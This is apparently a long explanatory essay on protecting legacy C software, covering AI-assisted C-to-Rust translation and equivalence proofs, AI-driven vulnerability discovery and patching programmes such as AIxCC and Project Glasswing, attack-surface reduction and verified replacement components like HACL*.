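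Safe Rust can still fail in other ways. One common operation, "unwrap", stops the program if the value it is called on is missing. Wallach blames such a call for a Cloudflare outage in November 2025. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) also found in *SafeTrans* that some classes of C vulnerability survived translation into Rust.

### Swapping two numbers

A very small C function is enough to show why translation is hard:

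```c
void swap(int *p, int *q) {
    int old = *p;
    *p = *q;
    *q = old;
}
```

The function takes pointers to two numbers (their addresses in memory) and swaps the numbers. C2Rust, a tool that converts C into Rust by fixed rules, produces a function that does the same thing with the same kind of pointers. But it has to mark the function "unsafe", because the C code doesn't show how long the numbers stay in memory or whether both pointers hold the same address. The essay *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* points out that such output is as unsafe as the original C.

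A safe Rust version of swap takes two mutable references, which are pointers that the compiler checks. The function's body hardly changes, but Rust requires every reference to lead to a live value and doesn't allow two mutable references to the same value at once. C has no such rule, so a C sorting program may harmlessly call swap with the same address twice when an item is already in the right place. Rust's compiler rejects the equivalent call, so the translator has to find every caller, work out whether the two addresses can ever be equal, and perhaps rewrite the caller to pass two positions in a list instead.

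Translating larger programs requires many more facts of this kind, such as which function must release a piece of memory or how many items a pointer leads to. Arvinte and Cornelius describe a C data structure with a pointer that could lead to anything. Only a function elsewhere in the program shows that it leads to a particular kind of table. Their tool, IDEAS, found that function and gave it to the AI model, which chose the right type in all ten attempts.

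The essay argues that the problem is badly posed. For example, C keeps a loop's counter at a memory address that other code can change, while Rust's usual loop does not. Preserving everything that C allows would produce unsafe Rust, so the translator has to guess which parts the programmer meant. The essay adds that nobody can prove the guess right, because Rust has no formal semantics, a complete mathematical account of what its programs mean. The first objection is sound, so people sometimes have to decide what the old program was for. Researchers have found a partial workaround for the second.

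### From C to Rust in six steps

A careful translation goes roughly like this:

1. Capture the build. Engineers record which files, settings and libraries make up the program, because the same C file can produce different programs under different settings.
2. Translate literally. A tool such as C2Rust turns the C into unsafe Rust with the same structure.
3. Infer ownership. Analysis software works out which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, and which pointers may share it.
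4. Rewrite. A language model replaces raw pointers with references and C habits with Rust ones.
5. Check equivalence. Tests or proofs compare the new program with the old one.
6. Integrate. Engineers connect the new code to the software that used the old code.

IDEAS skips the literal translation and has a model translate one function or data structure at a time into safe Rust, starting with those that depend on nothing else. A one-line instruction makes the compiler reject any unsafe code. If the result doesn't compile, the tool prompts the model again, up to a limited number of attempts. IDEAS then generates a small wrapper so that the remaining C code can call the new Rust code, and runs the project's existing tests, if any, on the combined program.

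The wrappers usually need unsafe code. Developers can delete the wrappers once they have translated the whole program, but C programs can't use the translated code without them. A library that existing C programs depend on will therefore keep some unsafe code in its wrappers.

### Checking that the two programs agree

Suppose a C function stores the length of a string in a 32-bit number. If the string has 4,294,967,299 characters, the stored length wraps around to 3, and the function processes only the first three characters. A Rust translation also gets a length of 3 and sets aside space for three characters, but then goes through the whole string and stops with an error. The two programs behave the same on every string anyone is likely to type.

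Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this. Differential fuzzing, which runs both programs on the same generated inputs and compares the results, would too, unless it happened to try a string of over four gigabytes. Bounded checking can reason about many inputs at once, but only for a limited number of passes through each loop. A refinement proof has no such limit, and it shows that the Rust program can only do things the C program could also have done.

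That definition allows a translation to be safer than the original. C's rules let a program do anything after certain errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, so a Rust program that stops or refuses the input in those cases still counts as a correct translation. The safer password checker could therefore qualify. But if the C program calculates the wrong tax without breaking any rule of the language, the Rust program has to calculate the same wrong tax.

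The string example comes from Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. Their tool, R2C2, doesn't need C and Rust to share a formal semantics, because it compares the programs after compilation to LLVM's intermediate code, a simpler language that common C and Rust compilers both produce on the way to machine code. AI agents write each proof in Rocq. The researchers had a model translate 519 small C programs and gave the results to R2C2 and two earlier tools:

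| Tool | Method | No difference found | Difference reported | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | Refinement proof | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | Random tests, then bounded checking | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | Symbolic testing with limits | 147 | 74 | 298 |

Only R2C2's 486 successes cover every permitted input. The comparison is a little unfair to VERT, which had about four minutes for each program, while R2C2 averaged 23 minutes and $2.91 of AI use. But VERT also falsely reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct.

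R2C2 also raises false alarms. Only three of the 26 differences it reported were translation errors. One was the long string, and the other two occur when the computer runs out of memory. The C program then returns an error while the Rust program stops, a difference many developers would accept. In the remaining 23 cases, the C program had broken a rule of the language, usually by exceeding the largest allowed integer, but compilation had hidden the violation. Someone therefore has to review every reported difference.

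The programs were also tiny, averaging 13.3 lines, with none longer than 154. When Kim and colleagues tried a 312-line image library, R2C2 took 12.6 hours to prove the part that reads files and seven hours for the part that writes them. The proofs also depend on the correctness of several components, including a mathematical description of LLVM's intermediate code and models of 74 C and Rust library functions. The results are a good start, but nobody has yet proved a translation the size of a typical open-source library in this way.

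### Heimdall and the Linux kernel

Equivalence is easier to prove for programs that always finish within a limited number of steps. One example is eBPF programs, which Linux administrators use to monitor or filter activity inside the kernel. The kernel won't load an eBPF program unless it can show that the program's execution is bounded, so a tool can often follow every path through one. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) turns the C and Rust versions of a program into formulas and uses a solver to search for an input on which the two versions differ. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the versions are equivalent.

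Heimdall translated 109 of 115 eBPF programs from C to Rust with complete proofs, at an average cost of $3.04 each. It partly proved three others, and the remaining three were too complex. The guarantee holds only if every request to the kernel succeeds and any memory that the C program didn't set contains zeros. These conditions let the Rust version handle failures that the C version ignored. The translations still contain 15.5 unsafe operations on average, so they aren't fully safe Rust, although Heimdall's rules limit where those operations can appear.

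The checks greatly improved the translations. On a harder set of 51 programs, ordinary coding agents produced Rust that compiled every time, but only two to six of each agent's translations passed the kernel's checks, Heimdall's safety rules and the equivalence test. With Heimdall's feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 passed all three on 50 of the 51. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the ordinary agents weren't given the safety rules, but even the best of them produced only 11 translations that passed the equivalence test.

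Comparing the two versions also exposed nine bugs in the C programs. One program, filetop, could copy about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory every time it recorded a filename. Developers have since fixed eight of the bugs in the C code, so people who never install the Rust versions benefit too.

### DARPA's programme and Intel's results

Intel built IDEAS for TRACTOR, the programme that Wallach manages. DARPA (2024) wanted the translated code to be as good as a skilled Rust developer's and planned to hold public competitions during the programme. Six teams began work in June 2025. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes one team's plan to combine a translator with a tool that proves equivalence for multithreaded programs. Another team, from four universities, has a $5 million award and aims to produce code that working engineers can maintain, according to Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy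 Code for a Safer Future*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests all the teams' tools and publishes the benchmarks, according to DARPA.

In his 2026 keynote, Wallach had results only for small programs written for the purpose, and thought it was too early to say which team was ahead. By August, Intel had tried the laboratory's second benchmark, which has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. IDEAS produced translations that passed every test for 75 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 70 with GPT-5.4. Both models are now fairly old, so current ones would probably do better. But some projects have only one test, so passing every test may be weak evidence that a translation is correct.

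Many old projects lack good tests, so Intel asked Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 of the C libraries. On average, the tests exercised 88 per cent of the branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths, and cost about $13 a project. Translations that used these tests for feedback were as good as those that used the experts' tests. This eases one of Wallach's worries about legacy software, although none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines of code.

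A larger experiment shows that translated code can compile and still not work. Arvinte and Cornelius used IDEAS and Claude Opus 4.6 to translate about 112,000 lines of C from libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, and deliberately gave the tool no tests. The Rust version compiled and contained no unsafe code. Its help command worked, but "git blame", which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately because the translated code compared two memory addresses instead of their contents. The model had also left several file functions as empty stubs, which compile without errors.

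Repairs took only eight person-hours and $6.50 of AI use. After that, the program ran its benchmark script without crashing, and "git blame" gave exactly the right output on Git's own code. Other commands may still contain faults that nobody has looked for.

Interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, may be harder still to translate. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods had not been shown to scale to real-world interpreters, partly because an interpreter's data flows across many parts of its code. They are developing a separate tool for interpreters.

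### A dollar a line

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a non-profit organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, for $100 million. That is $1 a line, whereas the industry estimate Wallach cites for rewriting a billion lines works out to $1,000 a line.

The AI part of the budget, $5 million over five years or 5 cents a line, looks realistic. IDEAS spent about 55 cents on each of roughly 4,600 functions, data structures and variables in libgit2, or just over 2 cents a line.

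Checking the translations is the harder part. The budget pays for 15 Rust engineers to validate them, and over five years each would have to check about 5,300 lines every working day, or 11 a minute. Nobody can properly review code at that speed, so the plan depends on automatic checks. R2C2's proofs cost about 22 cents a line, which would add $22 million for 100 million lines. Larger programs would probably cost more per line, since the image library took more than twice as long per line as the small programs did.

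Bradley and Sastry expect the project to save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, that each such incident costs $4.8 million, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. The average vulnerability therefore costs $27,000, so the project would save $2 billion only if the chosen code contained about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or one in every 1,350 lines. That number may be too high, but even with a tenth as many, the project would save twice what it cost, provided that people used the new code.

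Android's memory-safety flaws fell sharply while Google left its old code in C, so translating a library may add little where many people are already finding and fixing flaws. The proposal sensibly favours widely used libraries with few maintainers, but it also calls for enough tests to check the translation, which neglected libraries often lack. Tests written by AI, like Intel's, could make more of these libraries eligible.

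The project doesn't seem to have its funding yet. *The Great Refactor* (IFP, 2025) calls for the US government to provide $50–75 million and for technology companies to pay 30 to 40 per cent of the total. In June 2026, the online version was still part of a series of projects that "need people to build them".

Writing the code is no longer the slow part. Developers reportedly ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. At that pace, nearly 49,000 lines a day, a team would get through 100 million lines in under six years. But the pace doesn't measure how many faults the new code contains. The libgit2 translation, for example, compiled, but one of its main commands crashed the first time anyone tried it.

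### Protecting C without translating it

Owners of old C code may not need to translate it. Fil-C is a compiler for C and C++ that keeps a hidden record of the memory each pointer may access and adds checks that run with the program. The program stops if it tries to write past the end of a buffer. Owners can keep nearly all of their source code, and their programmers don't have to learn Rust. But the compiled programs reportedly take one to four times as long to run and use three to six times as much memory.

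Whether that is worthwhile depends on the program. Suppose a company spends $20,000 a year on computers to run one busy C program of 30,000 lines. If Fil-C doubles the running time, the company needs twice as many computers, which adds $20,000 a year. Translation at $1 a line would cost $30,000 once, so it would be cheaper within two years. But a program that mostly waits for readings from a pump can run at a quarter of the speed without anyone noticing, if the controller has enough memory.

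CHERI moves these checks into the processor. A CHERI chip stores the limits of the permitted memory with each pointer and blocks any access outside them. Memory tagging, which Apple includes in its M5 Macs and iPhone 17, is a simpler hardware protection. It puts a four-bit label on each pointer and block of memory, and stops the program when the labels don't match. Four bits allow only 16 labels, so if the chip assigns them at random, a stray pointer has a one in 16 chance of going undetected.

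Wallach objects that new chips do nothing for "all the legacy computers in the world". The dam and power plant system on GAO's list had 23-year-old hardware, which its owner would have to replace to get either kind of protection. People replace servers and phones every few years anyway, so hardware protection could reach the software on them without anyone translating it.

Some software will need hardware protection even after translation. Arvinte and Cornelius explain that firmware which controls hardware directly can't be written entirely in safe Rust, and that some devices have no Rust compiler. They recommend memory tagging as an extra layer in such cases.

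All these methods, including Rust's own checks, often stop the program when they detect a memory error. That is much better than letting an attacker take control, but a dam operator also needs the controller to keep running.

### Who looks after the new code

Translating a C program into Rust is a one-time job only if the maintainers adopt the Rust version. Once they abandon the C version, they no longer need to prove that the two match, and the Rust compiler checks memory safety on every later change. If they keep working in C, someone has to translate and check each new release, and users of the Rust version have to wait for every security fix.

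Maintainers have good reasons to hesitate. Many are volunteers who know C well but little Rust, and Bradley and Sastry call the shortage of Rust expertise a common bottleneck. Their budget includes $10 million for grants to maintainers and five people to help with adoption. If proofs like R2C2's can cover whole libraries, they could supply the evidence that Wallach expects teams to want before they switch.

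The quality of the new code matters too. When C2Rust translated a three-line program that greets the user by name, it produced more than 30 lines of unsafe Rust, while a person needed about five lines of safe Rust. A maintainer who inherited thousands of lines of C2Rust's output might reasonably prefer the old C. AI models usually write more readable code, but a maintainer who doesn't know Rust will still need an AI model or another programmer to change it.

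Operators also have to install the translated version, and Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software. A safe Rust version of a library inside a factory controller won't protect the factory until somebody builds and installs new firmware that includes it.

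## Finding and patching flaws automatically

If an owner can't get an old program proved correct or translated, they can still repair its flaws as they're found. AI tools now find such flaws in large numbers and write many of the repairs. This heuristic approach often works, but it comes without a guarantee, because removing one flaw doesn't prove that no others remain.

Patching suits entrenched systems because a typical patch alters a few lines and leaves the data, the interfaces and the staff's habits as they were. For the water company, V falls to zero because nobody is proving anything, and K shrinks to the cost of testing and installing an update. The benefit b also shrinks, because the company gets one repair instead of a guarantee.

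### From a crash to an installed fix

Take the stream-reading library whose read function caps each request at the total size of the stream, when it should use the number of bytes left. Dealing with that flaw takes seven steps:

1. Find it. A model reads the code, or a fuzzer runs it, and flags the read function.
2. Reproduce it. The tool builds an input that triggers the flaw, such as a 64-byte stream and two requests for 40 bytes. The program crashes, so the flaw is real.
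3. Judge its severity. Somebody works out whether an attacker could cause those two requests, and what the attacker would gain.
4. Write a patch. The right change makes the function subtract its current position from the stream's size before it applies the cap.
5. Check the patch. The tool rebuilds the library, then runs the crashing input and the library's own tests.
6. Get it accepted. The maintainer reads the patch, perhaps rewrites it, and releases a new version.
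7. Get it installed. Everyone who uses the library has to update it, including manufacturers that built it into their devices.

The checking step can accept a patch that leaves the flaw in place. Suppose a model caps every request at 32 bytes instead. The two requests for 40 bytes now return 32 each, which together use exactly the 64 bytes in the stream, so the crash disappears. The library's fuzz test still passes because it reads only once. But a third request would read past the end of the stream, as the second did before the patch.

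Severity is hard to judge from source code alone, because it depends on how people run the program. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, rated a flaw in the program Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. Of eight flaws that the model rated critical, only one kept that rating after review, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026).

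### DARPA's contest

The largest public test of the first five steps was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models. The organisers built the scored challenges by planting flaws in 24 real open-source projects. Most of the flaws were written for the contest so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Some challenges covered a whole codebase and others only a recent change. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that only triggered the flaw earned up to two. Late or inaccurate submissions scored less.

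The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them.

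Press reports, including CyberScoop's, said the teams found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 61 per cent. Those figures use the organisers' original total of 70 planted flaws, which they later corrected to 63. DARPA also describes 68 per cent as the share of discovered flaws that the teams patched, but they patched 43 of the 54 they discovered, which is 80 per cent.

The results on real flaws are less encouraging for old infrastructure, much of which runs on C. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and found that the systems had patched 12 of them.

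DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a successful task did not have to produce a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines it as any of four things, including triggering a flaw or judging somebody else's report of one. The seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure overstates what one system would cost, because the teams repeated much of each other's work.

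Much of the difference between the teams came from reliability. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80 per cent more points than the runner-up, and its system kept scoring throughout. The network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably knocked out two rival systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques could have finished in the top three.

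DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. It also offered $1.4 million to teams that could show they had deployed their tools in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The runner-up's system is still available, according to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*. But the contest systems ran on clusters of rented computers, with a budget of hundreds of dollars per challenge, and a volunteer maintainer may have one laptop. Zhang and colleagues describe a follow-up project, OSS-CRS, that has started to make the tools easier to adopt. It is unclear how many infrastructure projects use them.

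AI companies have built similar tools. Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025 and said it had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude Security helps customers write patches, but a person must approve each one, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

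Insisting on that approval is sensible, because a patch can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching agents the contest's planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check, and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 wrong (38 per cent) and 26 of the 57 from an agent called MultiRetrieval (46 per cent). The top two teams in the contest did better, with about 16 and 21 per cent of their patches wrong.

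Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, an agent would stop a program looping forever by setting a maximum number of passes. Others removed the flaw but broke something else. One gave images the wrong colours along their edges, and another introduced a memory leak. The projects' tests didn't cover these cases.

Other studies found the same problem. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), only 24.8 per cent of the AI-written security patches were fully correct, and 51.4 per cent neither removed the flaw nor kept the program working properly. Another 10.3 per cent kept the program working but left it insecure. The paper describes these as the riskiest to deploy, presumably because nothing appears to be wrong. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) describes a patch that checked for a missing value but not for a number too large for 32 bits, so it stopped the known attack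 but not others that exploit the same flaw.

People also write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists examples from three popular Python packages, one of which, PyYAML, later let attackers run their own code.

Most of these figures come from old models. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiRetrieval on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and current models would probably write fewer bad patches. Better checks also help. One team, Shellphish, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch and had no wrong patches, although it may also have had easier flaws to fix.

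Proof could also help check patches. R2C2 proves that a Rust translation does only what the original C program was allowed to do, and in principle a similar tool could compare a patched C program with the unpatched one. Such a tool would have caught the wrong colours, because the original program handled those images correctly. It would be less useful for flaws such as a faulty password check, where the original program breaks no rule of the language and the patch is meant to change its behaviour.

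### Project Glasswing in numbers

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to companies and open-source groups so they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026).

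Anthropic publishes the results of its own scans on a dashboard, which gives totals, and in a ledger, which has a separate entry for each finding. It names the project and the flaw in the ledger only after the maintainer has had time to fix it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. At that time the ledger showed 27 fixes, according to *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* by Patrick Garrity, who has followed the project since it began and works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities.

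| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Patched (dashboard) | Fixed (ledger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 27 |
| Late August | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

The August figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The first column counts candidates, which are all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude has produced, before anyone checks them.

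Garrity's analysis of the November ledger reached the press through Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The counts add up, but some of the magazine's percentages don't fit them. The correct ones are:

| Stage on 2 November | Findings | Share of candidates | Share of the 5,276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% | |
| Entered in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% | |
| Neither duplicate nor withdrawn | 5,276 | 13.9% | 100% |
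| Reported, not listed as fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 92.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Listed as fixed | 217 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The 4,866 reported findings are 92 per cent of the 5,276 and 13 per cent of all candidates, but the magazine described them as almost 13 per cent of the 5,276. The fixed findings are just under 0.6 per cent of the total, though the magazine put them at less than 0.5 per cent.

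The magazine describes the 5,276 findings as validated, real and unique. But Anthropic (2026) sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that they may include false positives. The 5,276 are therefore better described as findings that Anthropic hasn't withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

### Fixes missing from the ledger

On 2 November the dashboard counted 412 more fixes than the ledger did. Many are probably real fixes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed yet. Its policy includes a 90-day disclosure period, a 45-day wait after a patch, and extensions and exceptions, according to Garrity. If a maintainer fixed a flaw in October, in November the ledger could still list it as only reported.

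But the 45-day wait can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard already showed 421 patches in late August, and more than 45 days later the ledger still listed only 217, so about 200 fixes had waited longer than that. Extensions or slow record-keeping may explain the rest. Outsiders can't check this until Anthropic reveals the entries.

Maintainers kept fixing flaws, but slowly. The dashboard gained 208 fixes between about September and November, and by its count maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled, because the ledger gained only 15 between his analyses in those two months.

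Anthropic wrote in May that finding flaws had become far easier and that the bottleneck was the human capacity to sort, report and fix them. On 8 October it said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Less than four weeks later it had nearly 9,000 more.

The outside firms that review findings for Anthropic confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they examined. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms also probably didn't get a random sample, a concern that Echo, a software security company, raised about the May figures, according to Help Net Security. The rate may therefore be much lower among the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed.

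Anthropic responded to the shortage by sending more unreviewed reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them. It also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and has them sort the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but gives maintainers more to do. If they keep patching at the autumn's pace of 208 flaws in about ten weeks, they will need about four years to fix the 4,458 unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported. Maintainers will dismiss many of those reports, which will shorten the queue, but new ones keep arriving.

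### Curl and Firefox

Curl, a data-transfer program that billions of devices use, joined OSS Scanner in the autumn. On 5 November its maintainers received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The next day Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the maintainers had examined 34 of these and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

The final assessment was slightly harsher. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five findings were confirmed vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. Its recommended fix would have introduced the flaw it described into correct code.

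Stenberg still thinks the reports were good, because 41 of the 45 identified a real problem. But he complains that they were far too long and too readily classified bugs as vulnerabilities. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. Curl has also tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which partly explains the low number of vulnerabilities. He is wondering whether to stay in the programme if future findings are as trivial.

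Mozilla fared much better. It used Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, according to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Like Google with Android, Mozilla employs engineers to write the repairs and can deliver them automatically, but few open-source libraries have either advantage.

### Whether a program can run out of flaws

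With good enough tools, the maintainers of a program that no longer changes might eventually find nearly all its flaws. Nobody could prove that they had, but they could estimate how many were left by comparing the results of two separate searches.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams found 70, leaving about 30. If only two flaws had appeared on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 1,000. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two teams using the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the estimate would be too low.

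Different searchers do sometimes find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. But there is no sign that curl is running out of flaws. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by the time of Stenberg's November post, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that 22 were waiting for the October release alone. curl's developers also merged over 300 changes in a little more than three weeks this autumn, any of which could have introduced a new flaw. Programs that nobody changes any more are more likely to run out of flaws, but many of them run in old controllers that rarely receive fixes.

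The curl figures also show why patching will still matter even if translation becomes cheap. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities. The other 67 would have needed patches in any language.

Galois, whose business is formal verification, argues that defenders will lose a patching race because they have to find every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its maintainers fix 95. An attacker who finds ten of the original 100 at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If the maintainers fix 99, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Much of the protection therefore comes from fixing the last few flaws, which are likely to be the hardest to find.

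An attacker using the same AI model as the defenders, though, will tend to find the same flaws they did. This greatly helps the defenders if they searched first and users have installed the patches, but it hurts them if maintainers have yet to fix thousands of the known flaws.

So far, there is little evidence of a surge in attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 126 published vulnerabilities from Glasswing, and attackers were known to have used only one of them. Garrity said in an interview with Open Source Security (2026) that the number of reported vulnerabilities had risen sharply but the number that attackers exploited had not. Both sources cover only the first half of 2026 and only attacks that somebody noticed. Galois mentions that attackers used Claude and GPT models to try to break into water infrastructure serving Mexico's Monterrey area, which has more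 than five million people.

Even when maintainers fix a flaw quickly, operators may not install the fix. Mythos found a way to forge certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The maintainers have patched the library, but each manufacturer still has to put the new version into its products. Anthropic notes that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the patches. SANS, a security training organisation, has relayed a proposal that companies install some patches automatically, aim to install others within 72 hours, and allow seven days for critical applications. A utility whose vendor has stopped supporting its controller couldn't meet any of those deadlines.

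### Closing off code that strangers can reach

Developers can also reduce the risk from undiscovered flaws by removing access that nobody needs. This shrinks the attack surface, which is all the code that an attacker can reach. Suppose a server has 20,000 lines of code that anyone on the internet can reach before logging in, with one undiscovered flaw in every 1,000 lines. If the developers put 4,000 of those lines behind the login, strangers lose access to about four flaws.

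Anthropic used Claude to look for such opportunities in 25 large open-source projects totaling more than five million lines of code. It found nearly 500 issues, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. All eleven projects meant for users who log in exposed code to strangers unnecessarily. Some of the other problems came from conflicting settings. In one program, an administrator could require visitors to prove their identity with a certificate, but another setting, intended only to delay that check, turned it off completely. The program had accepted both settings together without a warning for 21 years.

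The main example was OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely. It contained 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new kind of digital signature. The feature was off by default, but the server ran some of that code before it checked the setting, so a stranger could reach it. TechRadar reports that OpenSSH's developers fixed this in version 10.6, and that about 20 per cent of the code is now out of reach for people who haven't logged in.

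This method is still heuristic, since the code that remains reachable can have its own flaws. It can also break the program for users who depend on a feature that looked unnecessary. Anthropic plans to add the method to OSS Scanner, which will test each proposed change against the program's existing behaviour and leave decisions about potentially disruptive changes to people.

Operators can sometimes shrink an entrenched system's attack surface without a patch. If a controller has a remote-access feature that nobody uses, the operator may be able to switch it off or block it at the network, even if the vendor went out of business years ago. Changing settings isn't always enough, however. In the OpenSSH case, switching the feature off hadn't closed off its code, so administrators who want that protection have to install version 10.6.

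## Replacing one component without changing the rest

The owner of a small, flawed component may do better to replace it with a proved one than to keep patching it. This is easiest with a drop-in replacement, which takes the old component's place without changes to the software around it.

To qualify, the new component has to match the old one in several ways, and each mismatch creates work for the owner:

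| The replacement needs | Otherwise the owner has to |
|---|---|
| The same interface | Rewrite the programs that use it |
| The same speed or better | Buy more or faster computers |
| The same build process and an acceptable licence | Change tools or get legal advice |
| The same behaviour on inputs that users rely on | Repair whatever breaks |
| Acceptable certification | Apply for approval again |
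| Someone to maintain it | Maintain it, or switch again later |

The behaviour that users rely on can include old bugs. If a program has always misspelled "error" in one of its messages, somebody may have written a script that searches for the misspelling, and correcting it will break the script.

If a component meets every condition, the only remaining switching cost is integration testing. The owner still has to run the whole system with the new component to find out whether the conditions hold.

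Suppose the water company could replace just the component that reads messages from its pumps. The proof costs $0.2 million (V), testing costs $0.3 million (K), and the company expects to save $0.2 million a year, or $1 million over five years. The savings exceed the $0.5 million cost, so the company switches, although it refused to spend $9.5 million on a whole new system. But if the new component has a different interface and adapting the other software costs $0.6 million, the total cost is $1.1 million and the company keeps the old component.

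### Proved components in everyday software

Researchers at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and the French institute Inria began Project Everest in 2016 to build formally verified replacements for the software that secures web connections. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) reports that customers picked the parts they needed and never took the whole set.

One of those parts is HACL*, a library of cryptographic routines. *HACL*, by Bhargavan, Beurdouche and colleagues, describes proofs that each routine is memory-safe and computes what a short specification based on the published standard requires. They also proved that the source code follows rules against leaking secrets through its running time.

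Mozilla was the first major user of HACL*. Mozilla's developers could copy a few files for each routine they wanted, and by mid-2025 about 17 algorithms in Firefox's cryptographic library came from HACL*.

Speed helped the Everest researchers win users for their verified code. Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, were interested in a very fast new version of Curve25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key. They lost interest when tests found several bugs in it. The Everest researchers started from the same version, wrote one that they proved correct, and made it faster than any other they knew of. Jason Donenfeld, WireGuard's author, used Everest's Curve25519 code in his work on the Linux kernel.

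Python adopted HACL* after a security flaw was found in Python's own hashing code. HACL*'s original proofs didn't fully cover what happens when a computer runs out of memory, so the researchers first had to revise both the code and the proofs. In April 2025 Jonathan Protzenko, one of HACL*'s developers, announced that Python contained 15,000 lines of verified cryptographic code.

A typical installation doesn't run all of that code. For example, HMAC checks that nobody has altered a message. According to CPython, the main Python project, Python uses the HACL* version of HMAC only if OpenSSL's version is missing or disabled. In October 2025, CPython's maintainers updated HACL* to fix a memory leak, a fault that memory safety doesn't rule out.

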